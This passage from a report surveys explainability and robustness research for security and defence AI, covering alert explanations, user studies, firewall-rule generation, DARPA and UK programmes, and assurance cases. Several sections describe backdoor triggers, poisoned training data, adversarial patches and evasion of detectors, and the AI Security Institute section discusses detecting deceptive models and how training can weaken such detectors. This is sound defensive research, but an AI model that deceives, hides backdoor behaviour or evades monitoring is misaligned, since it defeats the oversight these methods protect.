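| Similar past case | In March, a backup script with an expired password made 210 short connections to the same server | Whether this laptop runs the same script, and whether its password has expired |

The past case suggests the quickest next step but is also the easiest to misuse. Real password guessing from the same laptop would look much the same, so an analyst who closes the alert only because it resembles the past case could miss an attack. An operator looking at a supposed missile launcher can choose from the same kinds of explanation: highlighted pixels, a list of recognised parts, or a picture of a confirmed launcher. With five seconds to decide, the operator may have time to check only one.

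### What practitioners say they want

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each in 2021 and 2022. Seven were managers and only two were analysts. The researchers described four kinds of explanation, and 16 participants thought that similar examples would help, 16 the history of the flagged object, 15 highlighted features and 14 a confidence score. Only three had seen highlighted features in a security tool, and only three had seen similar examples, so most were judging those two kinds by their description.

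Ten of the participants would use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine would use them to understand the attack. None thought a confidence score would help them understand the attack. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check-engine light, because it reports a problem without indicating what to do. Others wanted to see similar cases only from their own network, or only from the last few months because attackers change their methods.

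Their main worry was that explanations would add work. One manager knew of nobody who acts on an alert without investigating it first, so an explanation that doesn't shorten the investigation only adds reading. An engineer feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

Bhusal and colleagues showed explanations to four experts, including the log specialist who disagreed with several methods' top choice. A malware expert said they would use only the methods that gave the top rank to the position of images in a PDF file. Two image experts looked at saliency maps of normal and altered pictures. One saw little difference between the maps, while the other saw scattered pixels in the maps of altered pictures. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' usefulness for deciding what to do as low for logs and images, and low to medium for malware. With one or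 two experts per task, these ratings are only a rough guide.

### What improves their decisions

Few researchers have measured how explanations affect decisions. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases, and more recent work still lacks them. *PROVEX* (2025) presents an explanation tool for analysts but leaves user studies to future work, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says few studies have examined how such displays change analysts' decisions.

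*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, such as a source address that was not on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar, and participants could open a short written reason beneath it.

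| Measure | Confidence bar | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgment | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants found the confidence bar least tiring but made their worst decisions with it. They made much better decisions with counterfactuals, although these took the most effort. Counterfactuals also took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, or 75 minutes over 1,000 alerts. Novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically.

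The study has no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four styles is better than a bare recommendation. It also doesn't separate alerts on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, and a high score is undesirable if the recommendation is wrong. Each style was tested on only 96 decisions, and the difference between the hybrid and counterfactual styles was not statistically significant. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

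Other tools try to fit explanations to the way analysts think. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) aligns explanations with analysts' knowledge of attacks. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model details of the network protocol and asks it to explain low-level events. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and actionable than those the model produced without this help. However, these judgements are opinions about the text, and analysts could rate a fluent explanation of a false alarm just as highly.

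#### Military decision support

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants received advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong on an easy trial, West Point participants had about 61% lower odds of following it than the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. For example, if 30% of the public followed such advice, about 14% of otherwise similar West Point participants would. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

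This result is encouraging for armed forces, but it concerns who receives the advice rather than how it is explained. A better explanation might have helped both groups or neither. The easy trials also gave people a fair chance of spotting the mistake themselves, which an operator looking at a blurred image of a distant vehicle may not have.

Research on how time pressure affects reliance on automation is inconclusive. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Results from a trial without time pressure may therefore not apply to an operator with a deadline.

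### Turning an explanation into a blocking rule

An organisation could skip the reading and let software act on the explanation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *XNIDS*, built a system that explains an intrusion alert and then writes a firewall rule to block the attack. It works like this:

1. Find out how much earlier traffic the detector needed. The system doubles or halves the number of past packets until the detector's score is within 0.01 of the original, then drops machines and protocols that make no difference.
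2. Make altered copies of these packets, choosing recent ones more often.
3. Fit a linear model to the detector's scores for the copies.
4. Decide whether the rule should cover one connection, one machine or many machines.
5. Adjust the rule to the blocking strategy that the network's operator has chosen, and translate it into the firewall's own language.

Step 3 resembles LIME, but it treats related fields, such as those that exist only in TCP traffic, as a group. The fit minimises

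(1/2n) Σ (y − g)² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p · ‖β‖ + αλ Σ |βᵢ|

Here n is the number of copies, y is the detector's score and g is the linear model's score. In the middle term, ‖β‖ is the overall size of one group's coefficients and p is the number of features in that group. The middle term removes whole groups, while the last term removes single features. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the penalty falls on groups.

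In step 4, the system counts what the suspicious packets have in common. In one example, 12 packets shared a source address, while at most nine shared a port or a protocol, so the attack probably came from one machine. Because the attack used a single protocol, a rule blocking one connection would have been enough, but the operator had chosen the "aggressive" strategy, so the system blocked the whole machine for 600 seconds.

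Wei and colleagues tested the explanations on four detectors. Removing the features they ranked highest lowered the detectors' scores faster than removing those ranked highest by five other methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. Repeated runs shared 81% to 91% of their top features, compared with at most 64% for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. Most explanations took less than a second, and writing a rule took about 25 milliseconds.

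The passive blocking strategy, which blocks only individual connections, stopped 74.3% of malicious traffic and 0.32% of harmless traffic. The assertive strategy, which uses the scope chosen in step 4, stopped 95.7% of malicious traffic and 1.46% of harmless traffic. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, that would cut off 14,600 of them. The aggressive strategy stopped 97.3% of malicious traffic, but also much of the harmless traffic from infected machines.

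The researchers then used the explanations to sort the detectors' false alarms by cause, and corrected each kind separately.

| Harmless traffic wrongly flagged | Correction | Samples blocked before | Samples blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From infected machines | Narrower rules, same detector | 136,425 | 0 |
| Disturbed by network conditions | Training on deliberately disturbed traffic | 44,371 | 15,369 |
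| Of a kind missing from the training data | Retraining with more data | 35,562 | 1,141 |

In the first row, the detector still flagged all the same traffic. The improvement came entirely from blocking only the machines' malicious connections. After the corrections, the passive and assertive strategies blocked less than 0.04% of harmless traffic.

A wrong rule can do more damage than a wrong alert. If 200 employees share one public address, a rule that blocks that address disconnects all of them. An attacker can also forge the source address of some kinds of traffic, which might trick the system into blocking a server the victim needs. The operator can list critical services that no rule may block, but this protects only the services somebody remembered to list. An expiry time on each rule limits the damage when it wrongly blocks anything else. Recorded traffic doesn't include complaints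 from users whom a rule would have cut off, so an organisation should first let the system propose rules without enforcing them and count the harmless connections each one would have stopped.

Attackers can also avoid triggering a rule. In a preliminary test with 600 altered attacks of three types, between 33% and 53% got past the detector. That is a high rate for a system meant to respond without human involvement, although Wei and colleagues call this relatively robust.

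### Explaining a learned cyber-defence agent

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a four-year programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, to develop agents that defend military networks by themselves. The programme ended in March 2025. Many of its agents used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent might isolate a ship's computer or restore it from a backup, and the crew would want to know why it had done so.

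The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led this part of the programme, describes a four-month project in which Cambridge Consultants recorded the activations throughout such an agent's network and matched individual neurons to facts about the simulated computers. This let them partly work out the state of the computers as the agent represented it, and which neurons mattered for each action. They also built a second network, Juvenal, to help connect that state to the action the agent chose. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) reports that the later neurons did not encode every observation. A display built on those neurons therefore can't show a fact that the agent has already discarded, even if that fact should have changed the decision.

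Another team, from the companies BMT and Mind Foundry, built a demonstrator with a step-by-step view of an attack and a separate view for reviewing it afterwards. It combined a replay of events with SHAP values and a breakdown of the agent's reward into parts. Incident responders could use the surrounding information to work out why an agent had acted, but they had trouble with negative SHAP scores. For example, if an agent isolates a server and the screen shows +0.4 for failed logins and −0.2 for "runs the navigation display", the negative score means that the server's role counted against isolating it. A responder could easily misread it as a sign that the role was unimportant.

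Participants liked explanations better when the listed features matched their own ideas about what should matter. They needed the explanations most when they disagreed with the agent. Both reactions make ratings hard to interpret, and Revell warns evaluators to separate the quality of an agent's actions from the quality of the explanation. A faithful explanation of a bad action is a good explanation, even though readers may rate it poorly. The newsletter reports no figures on whether people made better decisions, but it says the explanations were invaluable to the developers for debugging.

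In a third project, Decision Lab built a readable model to find malicious insiders in synthetic records of 2,000 employees. The interface worked well, but the model classified malicious behaviour poorly, so understanding its answers was of little use.

### Trust in wrong answers

The most serious objection to explanations is that they make people trust a model whether or not it is right. An explanation looks like evidence of careful reasoning, so a busy person may stop checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An explanation attached to an alert can't help with the second error, because a missed attack produces no alert.

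A rise in average accuracy can hide this effect. In the invented example below, people either follow the model's yes-or-no advice or choose the opposite.

| | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions if the model is right 80 times in 100 | Correct decisions if the model is right 50 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 80% | 40% | 76 | 70 |
| Advice and explanation | 90% | 70% | 78 | 60 |

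A trial with the 80%-accurate model would show a small overall benefit from the explanation, even though people catch only 6 of the model's 20 mistakes with it, compared with 12 without it. In this example, the explanation helps overall only while the model is right more than three quarters of the time, and an attacker or an unfamiliar computer network can push its accuracy below that.

The effect of explanations on over-reliance may depend on how hard they are to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the password example, an analyst can check the rule against the log in seconds, but has no quick way to check a contribution of +0.45. Effort also matters without an explanation. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed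 an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Another reply is that experiments exaggerate over-reliance by testing people who have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without evidence of over-reliance tested experts on tasks from their own field. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments, but an analyst near the end of a long queue also has an incentive to work fast.

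Designers can also ask people to decide before they see the advice. This reduces over-reliance, though *ContextBuddy* (2025) notes that such techniques can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. Its system instead shows evidence for and against each type of intrusion and lets the analyst choose. Analysts have no recommendation to copy, but a one-sided selection of evidence could still mislead them.

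### A trial that could show a benefit

The developer should first check that the explanations are faithful, since otherwise a poor result could be the fault of the method or of the whole idea. The trial then needs at least four conditions, with the same alerts appearing in each of them for different people:

- No AI advice.
- Advice without an explanation.
- Advice with the real explanation.
- Advice with a false explanation, taken from a different alert with the same verdict.

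The last condition is a placebo. If people follow wrong advice as often with a borrowed explanation as with the real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

The alerts used to test explanations must include both false alarms and missed attacks, and researchers must know the right answers independently of the model, for example by staging attacks on a test network. Some of the model's mistakes should come from unfamiliar traffic or deliberate evasion, because that is when people most need to overrule it. The main results are how often people follow the model's advice when it is right, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and how long they take. Researchers can also collect participants' opinions, but should report them separately.

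The size of the trial depends on how many decisions are needed in which the AI's advice is wrong. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in how often people follow wrong advice, the researchers need about 350 such decisions in each condition. If each participant sees eight mistakes per condition, that takes about 45 people, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Rajhans had 96 decisions per style. If the AI had been wrong one time in five, only about 19 of them would have involved a mistake.

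A trial needs many more mistakes and attacks than occur on a normal day, so the researchers should recalculate the results for realistic rates, as in the table above. They should also recruit the people who will use the system and give them a normal workload. Trials with military operators should test both the real time limit and a longer one, and allow "ask for more information" as an answer. People can die if an operator rejects a correct warning or accepts a wrong one, so the researchers need to agree on how much weight to give each error before they see the results.

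People may also stop reading explanations once the novelty wears off. After deployment, a security team can keep checking for this by mixing a few staged alerts with known answers into the queue each week, including some with wrong advice.

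## What government and university research programmes contribute

University security researchers usually start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For malware, they might assume that the attacker can submit files to a detector but can't see its weights. They then try to fool the detector within those limits, adapting their attacks to any defence.

Government programmes start from a mission, such as searching drone video for vehicles. An agency pays several teams to work on the same problem and, in the strictest programmes, has an independent laboratory test their entries on data the teams have not seen. TrojAI worked this way, and its test teams could train far more models than most university groups.

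However, the testers build the backdoored models for a hidden test in advance, so they don't adapt them to the detectors as a real attacker would. University research tends to include attackers who adapt, but its data is often poor, as Willinger and colleagues found for published traffic models.

### XAI: testing explanations on people

DARPA's XAI programme (explainable artificial intelligence) ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the open toolkit it produced. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe two test problems. In one, an analyst searches large amounts of video, images and text for events of interest and decides which of the system's suggestions to pursue. In the other, an operator decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Eleven teams built systems for one or both problems, and a twelfth studied the psychology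 of explanation.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, prepared a framework with four conditions:

- The explainable system with its explanations switched off.
- The same system with explanations.
- The same system with only part of each explanation.
- A conventional system that cannot explain itself.

The last condition matters because an explainable model may be less accurate than a conventional one. Suppose users make 74 correct decisions out of 100 using the explainable system without explanations, 79 with explanations, and 80 using the conventional system. The explanations help, but users would still do slightly better with the conventional system. None of the four conditions used false explanations as a placebo.

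In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment. There was no common hidden test, so the results can't be used to rank the teams' methods.

The programme tested explanations on 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them unsupervised, according to DARPA slides hosted by the National Academies. Many of these were probably online volunteers or paid workers with no stake in the task, which limits what the studies can show about analysts and operators. According to the same slides, letting users give a self-driving system advice as written rules raised their trust more than explanations alone did and, more usefully, made the system safer.

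Burnett (2021) summarises a series of studies at Oregon State University that began by comparing four combinations of saliency maps and explanations of an agent's expected rewards. None was clearly the best. The group had more success with a structured after-action review, which helped people find flaws in the AI's reasoning. A literature review by MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that researchers often don't test explanations on people, so even inconclusive user studies are valuable.

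XAI also funded early work on causal interpretability. A team led by Charles River Analytics searched trained networks for concepts that a user would recognise. It then systematically added or removed these concepts, measured the effect on the network's output, and built a causal model from the results. The team applied this method to image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents. In 2026, DARPA was still asking researchers to turn causal interpretability from academic demonstrations into something operators could use.

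### GARD: attacks and defences in a test bed

DARPA's next programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), was about attackers. It began with image models, and DARPA (2019) planned to move on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences usually worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often measured them in simple ways that might have little to do with security.

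GARD mainly produced tools for better tests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started before the programme, contains attacks and defences for altered inputs, poisoned training data, copying a model by querying it, and using a model's answers to learn about its training data. Armory, a test bed, runs such attacks in set scenarios that researchers can change. DARPA (2021) intended it to check that a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks. GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors.

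A developer could measure a vehicle detector's accuracy on ordinary images, add an adversarial patch to the images, switch on a defence and measure again. Changing the patch's size and position would show whether the defence works in general or only against the first patch.

These tools have lasted longer than many research products. The maintainers of *armory-library* turned the test bed into a general Python package. IBM also extended its toolbox with JATIC, a Pentagon programme for testing AI. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes this extension as intended for defence uses such as drones and surveillance. GARD was meant for developers of all kinds, and its manager said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that a related programme covered specifically military needs.

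It is uncertain how well the results apply to real weapons and sensors. In slides for a later programme called SABER, DARPA (2025) describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as unknown and says that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. SABER uses a team of testers who combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA hypothesises that such a team can assess a battlefield system better than a team without these techniques. An attacker who can jam a drone's video link may not need an optimised patch, so testing only the detector's robustness could miss the easiest attack.

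XAI and GARD overlapped little. XAI's user tests did not centre on an attacker, although one of its methods estimated backdoor triggers from adversarial examples. GARD's tools measure how often an attack works but do not explain why. If a patch hides a truck from a detector, a developer still needs an explanation method to find out whether the patch covers a feature the detector relies on or adds evidence for something else. Adding pictures of partly hidden trucks to the training data might help with the first fault, while adversarial training might help with the second.

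### AI Forge

DARPA brought interpretability and robustness together in AI Forge. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners. In 2023, about 200 people attended DARPA's two AI Forward workshops, which supplied ideas for short exploratory projects, according to the agency's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

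At the AI Forge workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on a list of research problems. In June, DARPA published 15 of them, five in each of three research areas. The robustness problems cover poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of agents, models that keep learning in service, and credible benchmarks. DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee clean data for a model trained on the internet, which fits Souly and colleagues' results on poisoning.

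DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial use. This is only partly true of interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced much of the recent work on language models. The argument is stronger for military sensors, classified networks and failures that an agency has to investigate without the supplier's help.

#### Operational interpretability

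DARPA's stated goal for the five interpretability challenges is "operational interpretability", meaning methods that work at scale, suit a particular user's job and help that user anticipate failures and intervene. Researchers must be able to check the explanations and measure their value on tasks that resemble real missions. The table lists the five challenges next to the closest existing methods.

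| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Closest existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Show which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | Changing activations; attribution graphs, which cover one prompt each |
| Failures after long sequences of steps | Find the root cause without access to the model's internals | Short behavioural tests; rerunning a case with one thing changed |
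| Automated interpretability | Produce explanations for different users from text, images and sound, and keep checking them | Natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be false |
| Interpretability of agents | Trace goals, plans, use of tools and changes to memory | Probes that flag a harmful step but do not explain it |
| AI for scientific discovery | Evaluate results that are beyond human experts | Machine-checked proofs, where the result is mathematical |

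The second challenge is probably the most relevant to an agency that rents a closed model. Suppose an AI agent plans deliveries over 300 steps. At step 12 it reads a distance in miles as kilometres, and at step 290 it sends out trucks with too little fuel. An investigator with a complete record can restart the agent from step 12 with the correct unit. The agent's output varies between runs, so the investigator needs to repeat the test several times. If the trucks run short in 18 of 20 reruns with the original error and in 1 of 20 with the correct unit, the unit error is very likely the cause. Choosing which step to change is the hard part, because testing each of the 300 steps 20 times would take 6,000 reruns.

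For the causal challenge, an explanation should make a prediction that can turn out wrong. One might predict that a planning agent will ask for help whenever its map is more than a day old. If testers supply maps older than that in 50 exercises and the agent asks for help in only 31, the explanation has failed, even if it sounded sensible. DARPA has not set numerical targets for any of the five challenges, although its CLARA programme limits each level of an explanation to about ten items. Without similar targets, each team could claim success by its own measure, as XAI's teams could in their first phase.

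#### Money and access

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked universities to describe their capabilities and mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. It received nearly 130 responses. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting computing costs, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. Each university could submit only one proposal, on one challenge. A governing council picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, which have 12 months to produce a demonstration.

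Marge (2026), who manages the programme for DARPA, writes in *Frontier AI for National Security* that AI companies provide computing and credits for their models, agencies provide problems and realistic data, and universities provide the researchers. This arrangement could remove two common weaknesses of university studies, small models and old public datasets.

The form of access may limit the causal work. In the first cycle, teams use models through the cloud instead of running their own copies. If they get only the ordinary customer interface, they will see only outputs and won't be able to patch activations. They would then have to work on open-weight models and hope that the results apply to the companies' best models. The programme also asks for permissive open-source licences, which let other researchers check the tools but also let attackers study them.

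#### The second cycle

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is out. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance. The two interpretability challenges are now to predict emerging failures early enough to act, and to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it. The work on scientific discovery has moved to AI assurance.

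The narrower list is an improvement because a tester can check the outcomes of both remaining challenges by seeing whether a predicted failure happens and whether a correction prevents it. Automated explanation and the interpretability of agents no longer have their own headings, although a team would probably need both to explain an agent's failure.

It is too early to judge results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed, but in late August 2026 the platform showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals appears to have announced any awards since then. DARPA will revise the list about twice more before a 12-month project starting at the end of 2026 finishes.

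### British research

Britain's closest counterpart to AI Forge is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO cyber defence conference in 2024. *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* gives the government's initial funding as £8.22 million, enough for about seven AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap. The partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC, two government departments, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. At Oxford, the money supports a first group of ten doctoral students across five departments, as well as research on AI supply chains and national readiness.

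LASR puts more weight on building a research community and an industry than on a competition. *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, published by LASR, describes Plexal's role as bringing in companies and the Turing Institute's as commissioning research from other universities. LASR's stated purpose is to detect, disrupt and deter threats to and from AI. It does not single out interpretability and has no published equivalent of TrojAI's hidden tests. Training researchers may matter more in the long run, but its value is harder to measure. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, took a more mission-led approach in its programme on cyber-defence agents.

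#### EnnCore: explanation and proof

EnnCore, a project at the universities of Manchester and Liverpool, tries to connect explanation with formal verification. Manino, Carvalho and colleagues argue in *EnnCore* that system designers should be able to state a requirement in familiar concepts. Explanation methods would help translate it into mathematical constraints, and a verifier would then check that the network satisfies them. A doctor might require, for example, that a cancer diagnosis never change when one blood marker varies by less than its measurement error. The project's two case studies are diagnosing cancer and predicting household electricity use, but a similar requirement could apply to a sensor on a vehicle.

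The project aims to verify both the equations that define the network and the software that runs it. The two can differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a network raises an alarm when a total exceeds 1, and three weights of 0.334 add up to 1.002. If an engineer rounds the weights to two decimal places to save memory, they add up to 0.99 and the alarm doesn't sound. A proof about the original weights would not rule out this error.

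Network size is the main obstacle to verification. Each unit that replaces negative totals with zero is either active or inactive, so the factory intrusion detector, with 24 such units, has about 17 million possible combinations. A network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰. A verifier can rule out many combinations without checking them individually, but in the worst case the work still grows extremely fast as units are added. Approximate methods can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. Manino and colleagues acknowledge that even these methods could not handle networks of industrial size. Their paper mostly describes planned work. When it was written, they had analysed the security needs of both case studies but had not yet adapted a robust training method from images to medical data.

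### Methods that do not scale

Many of the methods these programmes funded suit models much smaller than the ones agencies now want to use. XAI worked on image classifiers and game-playing agents, GARD started with images, and TrojAI's largest language model had 9 billion parameters. Some of the products remain useful because drones and intrusion detectors still use small networks. For large language models, the evaluation methods remain more useful than the explanation methods, because TrojAI's hidden tests and XAI's comparison with a conventional system work for a model of any size.

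The UK's AI Security Institute is trying to fund work that will stay useful for longer. In *Interpretability*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, it warns that current techniques may not work on future models. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and their features may not activate on every example of the concepts they seem to represent. Methods for changing a model's activations while it runs have shown promise in early studies, but none is reliable yet.

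The institute's priorities include detecting lies from a model's activations. A detector trained on true and false sentences might learn to recognise falsehood rather than an intention to deceive, and would then raise an alarm whenever a model wrote fiction. Developers can also make the detector less effective by accident when they train a new model. If a developer uses it to remove deceptive answers from a training set and it catches 90 out of 100, the next model learns from the ten it missed. The institute suggests combining activation monitoring with direct questioning, since questions can target a particular claim and activations might reveal a lie that the model tells convincingly.

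The institute also wants researchers to prepare for models that reason more in their activations and less in words, because naming features from the words that activate them may then stop working.

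## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy the model

An assurance case sets out the reasons for deploying a system so that other people can check them. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers often leave the argument unwritten, which makes mistakes in it easy to miss. For example, a case for using the factory intrusion detectors on other networks would have failed despite their high test scores, because it would have assumed that those networks resemble the one in the training data.

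### A short case for an intrusion detector

Suppose a company wants a neural network to flag attacks on its office network. The company could claim that for the next six months, the detector will be good enough to rank alerts for analysts on this network while the company's older detector, which looks for known attack patterns, keeps running. This claim is better than "the detector is secure", which is too vague to check, and it depends on six smaller claims.

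| Claim | Main evidence | What interpretability adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector catches at least 95% of attacks of the listed types, with at most 50 false alarms a day | Staged attacks; four weeks of the company's own traffic | Possible reasons for the errors |
| 2. Its verdicts don't depend on accidents of the training data | Explanations that a network engineer has reviewed; tests that change suspect fields; traffic from elsewhere | Much of the evidence, but only for features that somebody examines |
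| 3. An intruder who knows the detector can't easily evade it | Attacks by informed testers | A list of features worth attacking |
| 4. It has no backdoor | The supplier's records; screening | A recovered trigger can disprove the claim, but finding none can't prove it |
| 5. The team will notice if it stops working | Weekly staged attacks; checks for unfamiliar traffic | Early warning if different features start to drive the alerts |
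| 6. A wrong verdict does limited damage | Analysts make the decisions; the detector can't block traffic; the older detector still runs | Nothing |

Nobody can establish claim 4, and screening raises many false alarms when backdoors are rare, so the case relies on claim 6. The older detector may still catch an intruder who uses a trigger to hide from the neural network, provided the attack is of a known kind. If the company later switched off the older detector to save money, the case would fail even though the model had not changed.

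The kind of interpretability a project needs depends on whether it must explain accidents afterwards or cannot permit them at all. Ward draws this distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, written for a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems. A project that must explain accidents needs explanations of individual decisions, so it has to keep the records that make them possible. A project that cannot permit accidents needs enough understanding of the whole model to predict what it will do, which is much harder to get for a large neural network.

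### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the detector catches all of 300 staged attacks. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A detector with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. For larger tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

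The trials have to be independent. If the 300 attacks came from 15 campaigns, each with 20 nearly identical connections, the company has something closer to 15 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 18%.

The trials also have to resemble the inputs the detector will receive, and an attacker can choose inputs unlike those in the trials. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the trials, the 1% bound may be correct for ordinary attacks, while an attacker who knows the trigger succeeds every time. Running more trials of the same kind hardly helps. Even if the trigger occurred by chance in one connection in a million, 30,000 trials would have only a 3% chance of including it.

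Some authors want more than a statistical bound. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) argues that a system whose failure could cause harm needs guaranteed performance, meaning accurate outputs and the same output whenever the input is the same. The intrusion detector meets the second condition because a fixed network repeats the same arithmetic. A language-model agent often gives different outputs for the same input, so testers have to run each scenario many times. Carchidi also cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who would bar generative AI from any role in controlling weapons. Under that standard, better test results could not justify such a use. An assurance case can justify approving a system without a guarantee, but it has to state the remaining risk and who accepts it.

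### Why an explanation is not enough either

Suppose the engineer reads the explanations for 200 password-guessing alerts, and all of them give a high number of connections to a login port as the reason. That is a sensible reason for an alert, but the explanations don't show how many attacks the detector misses.

Testers can use the explanation to decide what to test. If the detector relies on a high number of connections to recognise an attack, an intruder who makes only one login attempt a minute may go undetected. Testers might stage 100 slow attacks and find that the detector misses 60. The company could then retrain the detector or lock accounts after ten failed logins. The NCSC recommends considering rule-based controls of this kind outside the model.

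A set of explanations also covers only a sample of the model's verdicts. If a shortcut decides one verdict in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. Unfaithful explanations can mislead even in a large sample, so the case for claim 2 should include the results of faithfulness tests.

Thorough testing can reasonably justify deploying a model that predicts when an engine needs maintenance, even if nobody can explain how the model works. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the same basis, because trials have shown that they work. The case for relying on tests alone is much weaker when an opponent can look for cases that the tests left out, because an explanation of the model is one of the few ways to find those cases first.

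### Official advice

The NCSC's machine learning principles are advice, and the NCSC states that they are not "a comprehensive assurance framework". The most relevant here is Principle 2.4, on choosing a model, which advises developers to try several types of model, to begin with "highly interpretable techniques where possible", and to use a neural network only if the project's requirements justify it. The NCSC gives this advice for security reasons, because a model with more capacity than its data needs may memorise training examples, give attackers room to hide malware, and behave unreliably on inputs unlike its training data.

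According to the NCSC, developers need to understand and be able to explain a model's behaviour to validate its security or robustness. This understanding helps them spot anomalies, predict how the model will react to unfamiliar inputs, and decide where it needs outside controls. The NCSC's principles don't specify an explanation method or a passing score, so two organisations could follow them and reach very different standards.

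The NCSC also recommends giving each class of user only as much detail about the model's outputs as they need. The intrusion detector's certifier and engineers might get full feature attributions, while other users see only a summary. This limits what an intruder with an ordinary account can learn.

NIST's work is also voluntary for most organisations. In 2021 it published four principles of explainable AI. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output. The third principle is close to faithfulness. The fourth would have counted against the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser.

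NIST also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The NCSC's principles link to the 2023 edition, which NIST replaced in 2025. The taxonomy is useful for checking whether a case has left out a kind of attack, but it doesn't set a required level of robustness.

### Binding defence rules

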